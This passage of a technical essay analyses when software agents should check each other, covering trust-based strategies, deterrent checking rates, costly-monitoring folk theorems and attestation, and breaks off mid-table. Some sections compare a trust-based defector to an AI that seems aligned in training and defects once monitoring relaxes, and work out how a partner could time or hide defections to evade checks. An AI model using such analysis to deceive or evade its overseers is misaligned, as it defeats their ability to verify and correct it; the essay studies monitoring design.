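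A threshold of θ = 1 would be enough to guard against AllD alone, because an AllD player defects in the first round and never earns a positive tally. A higher threshold helps against partners that cooperate for a while and then defect, because they must cooperate for longer before they can exploit reduced checking. Each round added to the threshold lowers a TUC player's total payoff by (1 − p)ε, or about 0.19. With θ = 10 instead of 3, two TUC players would still earn 0.90 per round.

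Han and colleagues reached the same conclusions with thresholds of 5 and 10. They also gave TUD players the same threshold as TUC players, which makes the test harder for TUC because TUD players then know exactly when their partners will start to check less. A real defector would have to discover the threshold, and Han and colleagues advise agents not to make that easy.

θ and p stay fixed as the population evolves. Perret and colleagues list this as a limitation, since agents might do better with other values, and the best values could change as defectors adapt.

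### Paying to watch a known defector

TFT and TUC both keep checking a defector after they have stopped cooperating with it. Over the game, either one loses 13.5 against an AllD player, of which 12.5 comes from checking and only 1 from being exploited.

An agent could instead stop checking as soon as it finds a defection and defect for the rest of the game, a response called "grim". Han and colleagues list grim among the strategies they left out, and acknowledge that real agents might not check when checking costs too much. The table compares the options at ε = 0.25. The last column gives the share of the population that must play a strategy before it out-earns AllD.

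| Strategy | Payoff per round with a cooperator | Payoff per round with AllD | What AllD earns per round | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 0.75 | −0.27 | 0.04 | 28% |
| TUC | 0.926 | −0.27 | 0.04 | 23% |
| Spot-checker | 0.938 | −0.315 | 0.16 | 29% |
| Grim TUC | 0.926 | −0.025 | 0.04 | 3% |
| Grim spot-checker | 0.938 | −0.085 | 0.16 | 10% |

Completely giving up on defectors makes it far easier for cooperation to start. It also makes the threshold more valuable, because a grim TUC player loses only 1.25 to an AllD player over the game, compared with 4.25 for a grim spot-checker.

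The long-run results also change if TFT, TUC and TUD players all stop checking and defect permanently once they find a defection. At ε = 0.25, the population of 100 then spends 14% of its time at AllD instead of 27%, and 50% at TUC instead of 40%. Agents cooperate 72% of the time instead of 58%. Much of the harm from checking costs in the original model therefore comes from conditional cooperators continuing to check partners they no longer cooperate with.

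Grim's drawback is that it never forgives. An agent that no longer checks can't discover that its partner is delivering good work again, and one false alarm would end a profitable exchange. TUC can resume cooperating under TFT, but it never goes back to checking less. Perret and colleagues note that letting partners regain trust might increase cooperation, but might also let defectors exploit that trust again, though only after another long period of good behavior.

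As a compromise, an agent could check a known defector in only a quarter of rounds. Against AllD it would lose 0.086 per round, about a third of what TUC loses, and such agents would out-earn AllD once they made up 9% of the population. If a partner went back to cooperating, they would still notice after four rounds on average.

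## How rarely a trusted partner can be checked

Once a TUC player trusts its partner, it checks in only a quarter of rounds. Han and colleagues chose that rate as a default, and a lower rate would save more on checking. How low the rate can go depends on how much the partner would lose if a check caught it defecting.

### The rate that deters defection

Suppose a self-interested partner knows how often the agent checks but not in which rounds. Every check shows whether the partner defected, and an agent that finds a defection never cooperates with that partner again. These assumptions are standard in the theory of repeated games, but the calculation below is derived from them here and does not come from a published model.

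A partner that defects in one round gains T − R = 1. With probability p the agent catches it, and the partner then gets P instead of R in every later round. It can expect w/(1 − w) = 49 later rounds, so getting caught costs it 49. Defecting doesn't pay if 49p is at least 1. In general, the condition is

p ≥ (T − R)(1 − w) / [w(R − P)],

which comes to about 0.02 in the running example, or one check every 49 rounds.

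A partner that defects permanently takes the same gamble every round until the agent catches it, so the same limit applies. At p = 0.0204, it could expect to collect 2 per round for 25 rounds, for a total of 50, exactly what it would have earned by cooperating.

At this rate, checks cost an agent 0.005 per round, compared with 0.0625 at p = 0.25. The condition doesn't include the cost of a check because the partner doesn't bear it. It gives the rate that is enough to deter the partner, but doesn't establish whether the agent would want to check that often.

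If a check misses a defection with probability m, the agent discovers a defection with probability only p(1 − m) each round, so it has to check at a rate of at least 0.0204/(1 − m). The required rate is 2.3% if checks miss a tenth of defections, 4.1% if they miss half, and 20% if they miss nine tenths. If they miss more than 98%, even checking every round is not enough. A TFT player can tolerate a miss rate of only up to 49%, because it resumes cooperating after each miss, whereas the agent here stops cooperating permanently once it discovers a defection.

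A partner that deals with many agents may behave well even if most of them never check it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models AI developers who sell to a population of users. A developer earns 4 per round from each user who adopts its system, minus 0.5 if it makes the system safe or a penalty of 0.1 if it doesn't. Users who check drop an unsafe system after the first of ten rounds. So a safe developer averages 3.5 per round from each user, while an unsafe one averages 3.9 from users who never check and 0.39 from those who do. If every user at least tries the system, safety is more profitable once about 11% of them check.

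### What a trust-based defector earns

The strategy that tests TUC hardest in the published models is TUD, which cooperates until it reaches the trust threshold and then always defects. Perret and colleagues compare it to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals during training and pursues others once they stop monitoring it closely. With P = 0, their formula for TUD's average payoff per round against TUC is

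(1/r) × [θ(R − ε) + T × (1 − (1 − p)^(r−θ))/p].

The term θ(R − ε) covers the first three rounds, in which both players cooperate and check. TUD loses ε in each round because it keeps the same tally as TUC, and it earns 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 over the three rounds.

The fraction (1 − (1 − p)^(r−θ))/p is the expected number of rounds in which TUD exploits its partner. TUD always exploits the first trusted round, because TUC can react only afterwards. It exploits the second with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on through the remaining 47 rounds. At p = 0.25 these probabilities add up to 4. TUD earns T = 2 in each of these rounds, or 8, and nothing after TUC catches it. Its total is 10.25, or 0.205 per round.

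TUC players earn 0.926 per round from one another, so a lone TUD player among them does much worse than they do and cannot spread except by luck. Lower checking rates narrow the gap:

| Checking rate (p) | Rounds in which TUD exploits TUC | TUD against TUC, per round | TUC against TUC, per round | TUC against TUD, per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.21 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| 0.10 | 9.9 | 0.44 | 0.96 | −0.34 |
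| 0.05 | 18.2 | 0.77 | 0.97 | −0.46 |
| 0.02 | 30.7 | 1.27 | 0.98 | −0.65 |

In a TUC population, TUD and TUC players earn the same payoff at p ≈ 0.035. Below that rate, TUD players earn more and can spread.

This is noticeably higher than the 0.02 derived above, almost entirely because of how the formula treats the end of the game. Han and colleagues describe a game that continues with probability w after each round, but their formula for TUD fixes its length at 50 rounds. If the ending is random, a defector has an average of 49 more rounds to lose, however long the game has lasted. In a fixed game it has 46 to lose just after the threshold, 5 in round 45 and none in round 50. Late defections therefore go largely unpunished, so the agent has to check more often to make defection unprofitable overall.

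If a partner knows which round is the last, no checking rate deters it from defecting in that round. At p = 0.25, a partner that knew the length of the game would do best to cooperate for 47 rounds and defect in the final three, gaining about 1.6. TUD doesn't do this because it defects as soon as it can.

### Too little checking and too much

Han and colleagues varied the checking rate and found that TUC is most common when it checks at an intermediate rate. If checks are free, it does best by checking every round. TUC players that check too rarely lose out to TFT when the cost of checking is low, to TUD when it is moderate and to AllD when it is high.

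The table above suggests why the best rate is intermediate. A TUC player that lowers p from 0.25 to 0.10 saves 1.8 over a game with another TUC player but loses an extra 4.4 over a game with a TUD player. It gains overall if fewer than about 28% of its partners play TUD. Lowering p from 0.10 to 0.05 saves only another 0.6 and loses a further 6.2 against TUD, so it is worthwhile only if fewer than about 9% of partners play TUD. But each reduction in p also increases what TUD players earn, which helps them spread.

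In the study, trust-based strategies generally increase cooperation, but adding TUC and TUD reduces it when checking lowers a player's payoff only slightly and TUC players rarely check. TFT already works well in that case, so TUC players gain little by skipping checks, and TUD players can exploit them because they check so rarely.

TUD probably succeeds in short games with very high stakes because TUC, like TFT, has difficulty getting back in, not because TUD drives it out. With payoffs multiplied by 1,000 and 20 rounds, a TUD player earns about 547 per round from TUC players, who earn about 1,000 from one another. A lone TUC player in a TUD population loses 49 per round, while the TUD players earn 150 from one another by cooperating for the first three rounds. AllC players can easily let TUD in. They earn almost exactly the same as TUC players at these stakes, so they can become common by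 chance, and nobody then stops a defector.

### Whether a defector can know the threshold

According to Han and colleagues, the worst case for cooperation is that TUD knows the threshold exactly. If a defector had to guess the threshold and defected in round 2, a TUC player would catch it at once, and the defector would earn only about 3 in the whole game.

A defector loses very little by guessing too high, though. It earns 1 per round while it waits, the same as an honest partner, and it can wait until any reasonable threshold has passed. Against p = 0.25, a defector that waited for 20 rounds without checking would earn about 28 over the game, well above TUD's 10. A secret threshold therefore mainly stops impatient defectors, but it also leads patient ones to deliver more good work before they defect.

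Keeping the threshold secret may also be difficult. If each check requires the partner to open its logs or rerun a job, the partner can count the requests and see when they become less frequent. Keeping the timing of the next check unpredictable is more important than keeping the threshold secret. An agent that checks every fourth round has p = 0.25 on average, but its partner can safely defect in the other three rounds.

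### Mistaken defections

So far every defection has been deliberate, but an agent can also deliver bad work by accident, for instance because a service it relies on has failed. Perret and colleagues model such accidents by switching each action to its opposite with a small probability. With an error rate of 2%, at least one of the two players makes a mistake in 87% of 50-round games.

Between two TFT players, a single mistake sets off alternating defections, just as a false alarm does. Two TUC players that already trust each other are much less fragile. If one defects by mistake, its partner checks that round with probability 0.25 and otherwise keeps cooperating. A partner that catches the mistake defects once in return, but the first player also checks only a quarter of the time. If it misses the retaliation, it goes on cooperating, and its partner sees this and cooperates again. Only one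 mistake in sixteen, about 6%, leads directly to alternating defections.

This protection begins only after the threshold. During the first three rounds both players check everything, so an early mistake does as much damage as it would between TFT players.

Perret and colleagues found that as errors increase, TUC becomes less common and AllD more common, but TUC still makes up a considerable share of the population at an error rate of 5%. They also found that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, adding the trust-based strategies raises cooperation most when the error rate is around 2% to 3%. The gain is larger there because errors hurt TFT more than they hurt TUC.

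An agent that checks less will overlook more mistakes but also more deliberate defections, and which matters more depends on the game. Perret and colleagues lowered p from 0.25 to 0.04 and found that cooperation rose in the Snowdrift and Stag Hunt games and fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the running example, p = 0.04 is barely above the limit of 0.035. A TUD player would exploit its partner for 21 rounds on average and earn 0.90 per round, close to the 0.98 that TUC players earn with each other.

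In a Stag Hunt, nobody gains by cheating a cooperator, so checks have little deliberate defection to prevent. In Snowdrift, an agent does best to keep cooperating even if its partner defects, so ignoring a defection harms it less than retaliating would.

### Would a forgiving Tit-for-Tat do as well?

Tit-for-tat (TFT) is easy to beat when players make mistakes, because a single mistake can lead two TFT players to alternate defections. Game theorists have known this for decades and have proposed several more forgiving versions. Neither Han and colleagues nor Perret and colleagues included any of them, so part of the benefit they attribute to trust may come from forgiveness.

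*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) reviews the main candidates. Tit-for-Two-Tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it ignores isolated mistakes. But a partner who predicts this can defect every second round without provoking retaliation, earning an average of 1.5 and leaving the Tit-for-Two-Tats player with 0 before the cost of its checks.

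Generous Tit-for-Tat avoids this by forgiving at random. It always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and it cooperates with probability q after a defection. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2023) gives the limit on this generosity. If cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, a population of generous players can resist AllD only if q < 1 − c/(wb). With c = 1, b = 2 and w = 0.98, q must stay below 0.49.

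Close to that limit, a mistake between two generous players leads to only about one retaliatory defection on average before they cooperate again. Generosity works from the first round, unlike the protection that TUC offers. Evidence from human players also supports forgiveness. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which noise sometimes changed their intended actions. When the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, the successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection, and many also forgave later ones. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, which models players who take turns, concludes that a cooperative strategy has to recover quickly from mistakes without letting defectors exploit it too much.

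A generous player that checks every round loses as much to checking as a TFT player. But it can decide whether to forgive before it looks, and skip the check if it is going to cooperate anyway. An agent that checks with probability 0.51 and otherwise cooperates without looking plays exactly like Generous Tit-for-Tat with q = 0.49. It earns 0.87 per round with a cooperative partner, compared with 0.75 for TFT and 0.926 for TUC.

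So the objection is a good one when players make mistakes. If forgiving players joined the population, the extra cooperation that trust-based strategies produce at error rates of 2% or 3% would probably shrink. Forgiving players would be less of a threat to TUC on the cost of checking, because TUC checks a reliable partner far less often.

### A milder response needs more checks

Generous Tit-for-Tat has to check its partner in at least 51% of rounds, while an agent that permanently stops cooperating after it catches a defection needs to check in only 2%. The rates differ because a caught partner loses more under the second agent's response. If a caught partner loses L, it has no reason to defect as long as the checking probability p is at least (T − R)/L.

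Suppose an agent that finds a defection tells its partner it will suspend cooperation for a fixed number of rounds, then resumes as before. Both defect during the suspension, so the partner loses 1 per round, slightly discounted because the game may end first. In the TFT response, the agent defects once while the partner has to cooperate, so the partner gets −1 instead of 1.

| Response to a discovered defection | Expected loss to the partner | Lowest checking rate that deters |
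|---|---|---|
| Never cooperate again | 49 | 2% |
| Suspend for 20 rounds | 16.3 | 6% |
| Suspend for 10 rounds | 9.0 | 11% |
| Suspend for 5 rounds | 4.7 | 21% |
| Retaliate once, as TFT does | 1.96 | 51% |

The last row shows a weakness in TUC that can't appear in the five-strategy models. When TUC discovers a defection, it switches to TFT. This is enough punishment for TUD, which keeps defecting and gains nothing more. But a partner could defect once after the threshold and then cooperate for the rest of the game. It would gain 1 immediately and risk a 25% chance of losing 2 in the next round, for an average gain of about 0.5. None of the five strategies does this, so their failure to exploit TUC at p = 0.25 doesn't show that this rate is safe against a partner looking for any profitable deviation.

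At the lowest rate in each row, permanent punishment is no harsher on average than a suspension for a partner that makes honest mistakes. The expected loss from a mistake is 1 in every row, which just cancels what the partner gained by it. Permanent punishment ends the relationship after 2% of mistakes and leaves the other 98% unpunished, while a five-round suspension punishes about a fifth of them, but bearably. An agent that wants to keep good partners may prefer the suspension, even though it needs about ten times as many checks.

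### Losing trust and regaining it

Once TUC catches a partner defecting, it checks that partner more often for the rest of the game, even if the defection was a mistake. If an otherwise reliable partner defects by mistake in 2% of rounds, a trusting TUC player will notice at least one of those mistakes in about 21% of games. It then spends an extra 0.19 per round checking a partner that was never trying to cheat.

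Perret and colleagues point out that if TUC players could trust a partner again, a defector would first have to behave well for a while. This would only partly protect TUC players. If p = 0.25 and a TUC player trusts its partner again after three cooperative moves in a row, the partner can defect until it is caught, accept one retaliation, cooperate until it has regained trust and then start again. An average cycle lasts 7 rounds and earns the partner 9, compared with 7 for honest cooperation. The TUC player ends each cycle with a loss of about 1. If the TUC player required 20 cooperative moves instead of three, the partner would still gain an extra 2 per cycle, but each cycle would last 24 rounds. A longer probation therefore makes exploitation less frequent, but it remains profitable.

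This is because the partner loses nothing during probation, since it still earns its usual 1 per round while the agent watches. To remove the incentive, the agent would have to withhold cooperation for a while before probation begins. At p = 0.25, the five-round suspension in the table would be enough.

Trust can also rise and fall gradually. *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) treats it as a level between 0 and 1 that depends on its previous value and the other player's latest behavior. The trusting player cooperates whenever the level is at or above a threshold. One simple rule of this kind would move the level a tenth of the way toward 1 after each cooperative move and a tenth of the way toward 0 after each defection. With a threshold of 0.7, a fully trusted partner would fall below it only after four defections in a row, so a few mistakes would not end cooperation. But a calculating partner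 could defect in nearly 30% of rounds and still keep the level just above 0.7. It would average about 1.3 per round and leave the other player with about 0.4, even if every check were free. A safer rule would lower trust much faster than it raises it.

Bashir and colleagues allow trust to recover in their model of users and developers. Their version of TUC returns to full checking when it finds a defection and can check less again after another run of good results. They also include a similar strategy for distrust, which stops adopting the product after several consecutive defections and checks only occasionally, in case the developer has improved. But each developer in the model is either always safe or always unsafe, so users never lose trust in a safe developer or gain it in an unsafe one. The model therefore can't show whether allowing trust to recover helps honest partners more than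 dishonest ones.

An agent that has made a mistake may also be able to repair the damage itself, because it can know about its own failure without checking its partner. Yi and colleagues designed a strategy that plays TFT until it recognizes its own mistake, and then does the opposite of its partner's last move until both are cooperating again. It goes back to TFT if its partner defects twice in a row while it cooperates. Two players using this strategy return to full cooperation three rounds after a single mistake, and neither has to judge whether the other meant to defect.

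A partner could also admit its mistake, but a defector can make the same apology. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* varied how much payoff a player gives up to apologize, and found that forgiveness can survive in the population if apologies are sincere. For a software agent, a refund or a free replacement could serve as that kind of apology. If the refund is worth more than the agent saved by delivering bad work, the agent can't profit by defecting and then apologizing.

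## Why an agent would pay for a check it expects to pass

Checking in about 2% of rounds is enough to deter a partner from defecting, but a self-interested agent would still rather not pay for those checks. The partner has already acted by the time the agent can check, and if the threat of a check has worked, the partner has done good work. The check would then cost the agent 0.25 and only confirm what it already expected.

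### The argument against checking

The argument runs as follows:

1. The partner cannot see whether the agent checks, so checking does not affect what the partner does later.
2. A check can therefore benefit the agent only by giving it information, and only if that information might change what it does next.
3. If the partner is certain to cooperate, the agent already knows what it would find. It gains nothing from a check and loses ε.
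4. So the agent does not check.
5. The partner can work this out, and it defects because nobody will notice.

Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2003) proved a general version in *Repeated Games with Observation Costs*. In any equilibrium where players do not randomize, nobody checks, and every round is an equilibrium of the one-round game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both players always defect. This holds for any positive ε, although patient players can cooperate fully if ε is exactly zero. The proof assumes that players receive their payoffs only when the game ends, since earlier payoffs would show them what their partners had done. Similarly, an agent that receives a set of tests and doesn't check them won't find out that they are inadequate until a bug gets past them.

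The 2% figure relied on the threat never to cooperate again after a defection. The same three economists explain in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2004) why this threat fails when checking is costly and the partner cannot see it. Both players expect cooperation in the first round, so neither checks. A defection would then go unnoticed, so even a harsher punishment would not deter it.

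Miyagawa and colleagues show that occasional defections are not enough to make players check each other, even though a check might then find something. Suppose each player defects with probability 1% in every round, whatever has happened before. A player is willing to randomize only between actions that give it the same long-run payoff, so defecting must always be as good for it as cooperating. It could then defect for the rest of the game without lowering its payoff, and it can follow that plan without knowing what its partner did. Knowing what its partner did therefore can't raise its payoff, so neither player checks.

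A check is worth something to an agent only if the agent is unsure whether it would do better by cooperating or by defecting. But a partner that does strictly better by cooperating will cooperate for certain, and an agent that knows this has no reason to check.

The 2003 paper avoids this problem by adding a third action, which could stand for refusing to trade. If both players refuse, each gets 0, and if only one does, each gets −1. The players mostly cooperate, occasionally defect, and check every round. After one of them defects, both refuse to trade for a while. An agent that skipped its check does not know whether to work or refuse. If it works while its partner refuses, it loses about 1, so a check is worth roughly the probability that the partner defected. For a check to be worth ε = 0.25, the partner would have to defect in about a quarter of rounds. Miyagawa and colleagues prove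 their result only for small checking costs.

An agent dealing with a stranger has a simpler reason to check. Suppose a fraction q of strangers always defect. If the agent identifies a defector in the first round and stops cooperating, it avoids losing 1 in each of the 49 rounds it can expect to follow. Checking lowers the agent's payoff by 0.25, so it is worthwhile if 49q is more than 0.25, which means at least about one stranger in 200 always defects. Once a partner passes, the agent knows that the partner isn't an AllD player, so another check is worthwhile only if there is at least a 0.5% chance that the partner has since switched to permanent defection. If partners switch with probability 1 in 10,000 per round, the chance reaches 0.5% after about 50 rounds.

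This gives a self-interested agent a reason to check strangers and then check less often, much as TUC does. But the reason to check is weakest once the partner has a good record, which is when a calculating partner would defect.

### Letting the partner see the check

If the partner can see whether the agent checked, it can punish the agent for not checking. The 2003 paper notes that cooperation is then an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma if both players stop cooperating after any defection or failure to check.

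The players don't have to check every round. Suppose that after both have delivered their work, a public random draw tells them with probability p to check each other. An agent that ignores the draw saves 0.25 and loses nearly 49. An agent that defects gains 1, and if the draw then calls for checks it also saves ε, because the exchange is over anyway. Defecting does not pay as long as

49p(1 − pε) ≥ 1 + pε.

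At ε = 0.25, a rate of 2.1% is enough. This calculation, which is in neither paper, shows why patience can make up for almost any cost. For every ε up to about 8.4, or 0.17 times the number of rounds still to come, some value of p satisfies the condition. In a game of 500 expected rounds, the limit would be about 86. A player that expects a long future has more to lose by skipping a check, so the pair can check less often. But at the limit of 8.4, the two agents check in 5% of rounds and keep only 0.59 per round.

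Hino (2018) lists two published models in which players can see each other's checks, in *A folk theorem in infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with small observation cost*. In one, from *Endogenous Monitoring* (Kandori and Obara, 2004), nearly efficient strategies have players check at random, as auditors do, and sometimes cheat even while cooperating overall. Kandori and Obara also consider two partners who share many tasks and choose which to check. Patient partners can come close to full efficiency if they share enough tasks, however much it costs to check each one.

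The other model, from Lehrer and Solan's *High frequency repeated games with costly monitoring* (2018), assumes that both players learn of every check and its result. The paper shows that if a check costs far more than a single short round is worth, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used here, the paper's argument applies once a check costs 2 or more, no matter how long the game lasts.

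The difference is who chooses when to check. Lehrer and Solan's players have no public draw, so an agent that wants to be unpredictable has to randomize for itself. It will do that only if checking leaves it as well off as not checking, so each check must lead to better terms later. In the agent's best equilibrium, no better terms exist, so the agent doesn't check at the start and its partner defects. A public draw avoids this problem because an agent told to check can be willing to do so just to avoid punishment.

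When agents are software, a partner can see only part of some checks. It can see that an agent has requested its log but not whether the agent reads it, so an agent that is sure the partner will pass could request the log and ignore it.

### Reporting what a check found

The partner can test whether an agent looked by asking what it saw. This works only if the partner sometimes does something the agent would not guess.

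Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, show this in a game with the same payoffs as the one used here. They divide time into segments of K rounds. In each segment, a player secretly picks one round to check its partner and two rounds to depart from the agreed action. At the end of the segment, both players simultaneously announce which rounds they picked and what they saw. If the announcements conflict, both defect forever.

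A player that guesses instead of checking will be wrong with probability 2/K. A player that defects more often than the plan allows risks being checked in a round where it claims to have cooperated, which happens with probability at least 1/K. These probabilities are low, but a sufficiently patient player won't risk losing all future cooperation. The players also adjust the next segment's payoffs to offset what each lost by checking and what each gained or lost from the planned defections. Neither then cares which rounds it picks, so both are willing to pick at random.

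This compensation makes two departures necessary. If there were only one, a player that had seen it would know that its partner had cooperated in every other round. That player could then falsely claim to have checked in the first round, where the cost counts for slightly more, and collect a larger compensation without risk.

Ben-Porath and Kahneman's theorem is a folk theorem, like the one for free checks, and it covers any finite checking cost and any number of players. It requires public announcements, a public random draw, sufficiently patient players and a game in which the players' payoffs can vary independently. Under these conditions, the players can achieve any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than the others could limit it to, except combinations on the edge of what is feasible.

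The players may need to be extremely patient. For each player to average 0.9 at ε = 0.25, the proof requires segments of at least 123 rounds, and its inequality holds only if the game lasts roughly 20,000 rounds on average. This is a sufficient condition, so a better design might work in shorter games.

Deliberately planted faults could give an agent a reason to check. Suppose an agent has to report on each delivery it is told to check, and a wrong report ends the exchange. If its partner plants a faulty delivery in 0.5% of those rounds, reporting a pass without looking has an expected loss of about 0.25, the same as the cost of the check. The partner would have to refund the agent for each planted fault, or it would profit from planting more.

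It would also have to record in advance which deliveries are deliberately faulty, because otherwise a partner caught cheating could claim that it was only a test. Software agents can do this by exchanging hashes of their statements before revealing them, so that neither can change its statement after seeing the other's.

The scheme still works when players get free clues about a partner's action, as long as the clues are unreliable. Ben-Porath and Kahneman point out that if a free clue sometimes revealed the truth, a player would wait for a round when that happened and report on that round, without ever paying for a check.

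### Combining free signals with occasional checks

Miyagawa and colleagues showed that players can test each other without announcements, using their actions as answers. Suppose each agent receives a free but unreliable signal of what its partner did, such as how often its own program crashes. For two players, the scheme works like this:

- In most rounds, both players cooperate with high probability, defect with a small one, and do not check.
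- Occasionally, with probability μ, a public draw after the round tells both to check.
- Unless a punishment begins, one player then takes an examination. It has to choose one action if it saw its partner cooperate and another if it saw a defection.
- The partner judges the answer from its free signal. In a later round it approves or disapproves through its own action, which both players check.
- Approval slightly raises the examined player's payoff in the next cooperative phase, and disapproval slightly lowers it.

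A player that skipped its check has to guess the answer when examined, so it is more likely to be disapproved of. The check still can't be observed, but the information it provides now helps a player pass the examination.

This gives another folk theorem, which holds for any finite checking cost. The game must have finitely many actions and allow payoffs to vary independently. The players also need public random draws both before they act and before they check. Every free signal must be possible whatever the players do, so that no free signal is conclusive. Each player's action must also affect some other player's signal in at least one situation.

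Patience helps because checks can be rare, so even a large ε adds little to the average cost per round. It also helps because a cooperative phase lasts longer when μ is small, so a slight change in its terms adds up to a large reward or penalty. In the proof, the penalty for skipping a check grows in proportion to 1/(1 − w + μw). With w = 0.98 and μ = 1%, this factor is about 34 rounds, and it cannot exceed 50 unless the game gets longer. For a target payoff of 0.9 in the running example, the proof's condition covers only costs below about 0.06, even if the free signals are as informative as possible.

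An agent can sometimes learn everything its partner has done so far by opening a complete log or inspecting stored deliveries. The 2003 paper describes how players could use such a check. They cooperate for T − 1 rounds without checking, then randomize between cooperating and defecting in round T and check the whole period. They then cooperate or defect in the next period depending on what they find.

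A partner can be certain to cooperate in the early rounds because the later check covers them. The check is still worth making because the agent doesn't know what its partner did in round T. If a long log cost no more to check than a short one, checking every ten rounds would cost 0.025 per round at ε = 0.25.

### Choosing at random whether to look

Hino asked whether cooperation could survive with only two actions, no announcements, invisible checks and almost no free information. In Hino's strategy, players randomly decide whether to check, and they may defect in the first round. After that, a player that has checked and seen cooperation continues to cooperate, while one that didn't check or saw a defection defects from then on.

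The partner knows that a player in the cooperative state is certain to cooperate, but not whether the player is still in that state, because the player may have failed to look last time. A check would reveal this, so it is worth making even after a long run of cooperation.

With payoffs R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + g and S = −ℓ, Hino's theorem requires g and ℓ to be positive and g to exceed ℓ by less than 1. It also requires the free signals to be almost uninformative, the players to be sufficiently patient and ε to be sufficiently small. The players can then get as close as they like to earning 1 per round. Hino also proves a folk theorem for the case with a public draw between acting and checking.

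The running payoffs do not qualify, because g and ℓ are both 1. Each round's probability of not looking depends on the previous round's, and each round multiplies any departure from its steady value by about −ℓ/g. Departures therefore shrink toward zero only if ℓ is smaller than g.

Changing S from −1 to −0.5 makes ℓ = 0.5 and satisfies the condition. Suppose the players want to earn at least 0.9 each, a loss of 0.1. Hino's proof first defines a small number

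e = [ℓ²/(54(1 + 2g)³)] × 0.1/1.1 ≈ 1.56 × 10⁻⁵,

and then allows any checking cost below

(1/16) × [ℓ/(1 + 2g)²] × e² ≈ 8.4 × 10⁻¹³.

That is about 300 billion times smaller than the running ε. The proof also guarantees the result only for games expected to last more than about 32,000 rounds.

This bound is sufficient but not necessary. Hino chose constants that make the proof work and did not look for the highest checking cost at which cooperation is possible. The true limit could be much higher, but this strategy must have some limit. In the example, a player in the cooperative state skips fewer than one check in 19,000, so it loses nearly the full ε every round. If it can lose at most 0.1 per round, ε cannot be much more than 0.1.

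Patience reduces this cost in the schemes that check rarely, but not in this one. To extend the result to patient players, Hino splits a long game into many separate games played in turn, and the players check almost every round of each. Skipping more checks would lower the cost and make the partner's behavior less certain, but a player that skips a check stops cooperating, so cooperation would break down sooner.

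### Fixing the checking rule in advance

In all of these schemes, an agent decides whether to check after its partner has acted. The designer of a software agent can make that decision earlier, by programming the agent to check at random in 2.1% of rounds. The agent can earn about 0.995 per round if its partners know this rule, but no more than 0 if they know that it never checks, because they then defect. The designer therefore gains by including the rule, even though each check is a waste when the agent makes it.

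Miyahara and Sekiguchi study a loosely similar arrangement, in which players automatically learn one another's actions with a fixed probability. Their games have a known end and their checks are free, so the model doesn't cover whether a designer would keep paying for them.

The rule deters a partner only if the partner has good reason to believe it is in force. The designer could publish the code and use attestation to show that this version is running. The checking rule must then be in the part of the program that the attestation covers, rather than in instructions the operator can change separately. The agent could make the timing of its checks unpredictable but verifiable by publishing a hash of its random seed at the start and revealing the seed at the end. The partner could then work out which rounds called for a check and ask for evidence that the agent checked in those rounds.

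Once partners trust the rule, the designer is tempted to drop it. This would save only about 0.26 in a 50-round exchange, but a designer with a million such exchanges would save about 260,000. If partners could never find out, the original argument would apply to the designer instead of the agent.

Even a small chance of discovery can deter a designer from removing the checks. Suppose partners permanently stop cooperating if they learn that the designer has removed them. Removing the checks for one round saves 0.005 and puts nearly 49 rounds of cooperation at risk, so it isn't worthwhile if the chance of discovery is at least about 1 in 9,500 per round. For an agent that checks in a quarter of rounds, the chance would have to be at least about 1 in 735, because removing the checks would save more.

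Partners could hardly discover the change by defecting and seeing what happens, because when an agent checks in only 2% of rounds, most defections go unnoticed anyway. A partner would have to get away with about 150 defections in a row before the chance that an agent still following the rule had missed them all fell below 5%. At a checking rate of 25%, 11 would be enough. A designer who chooses a low rate therefore needs outside evidence more, such as attestation or records of completed checks.

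The temptation to skip checks grows when computing time is scarce or an exchange is about to end. A long run of passes can also make the checks look like a waste of money, even though a successful deterrent would produce the same record. A designer might also keep the schedule but substitute a cheaper, less thorough check. Attestation would reveal the substitution only if it also covered the checking program.

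It may be safer if neither side can change the rule alone. In *The folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with endogenous private monitoring*, Carmona and Laohakunakorn (2023) let players choose in every round how monitoring will work. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome if one player can dictate the choice, but cooperation is possible if neither can and the way the game combines their choices meets certain conditions. The players cannot bind themselves in advance, so the result doesn't rule out cooperation when one designer can credibly commit to a rule. It suggests that two designers who can't make such a commitment should put the rule in a shared protocol that both must agree to change.

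The agents could also pay someone else to check. In *Endogenous Monitoring in a Partnership Game* (Sanktjohanser, 2020), a self-interested monitor offers to observe firms' actions with a stated precision in return for payment, and reports publicly. If monitoring is cheap enough, the firms can sustain collusion, which is cooperation from their point of view. The model assumes that the monitor commits to gathering the information it promised. A real checking service could save money by reporting passes without looking, so its customers would need to plant a fault occasionally to test whether it is checking.

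## Simulating a partner before dealing with it

Every scheme in the last section needs future rounds, because a check shows only what a partner has already done. If the partner is software, an agent can instead run a copy of the partner's program before agreeing to a deal and see what it does. The agent can then use the result, rather than a history of past rounds, to decide whether to go ahead, even if the two sides will deal only once.

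Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest, and she is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, it pretends to malfunction while Bobble takes the whole $150,000. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

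| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
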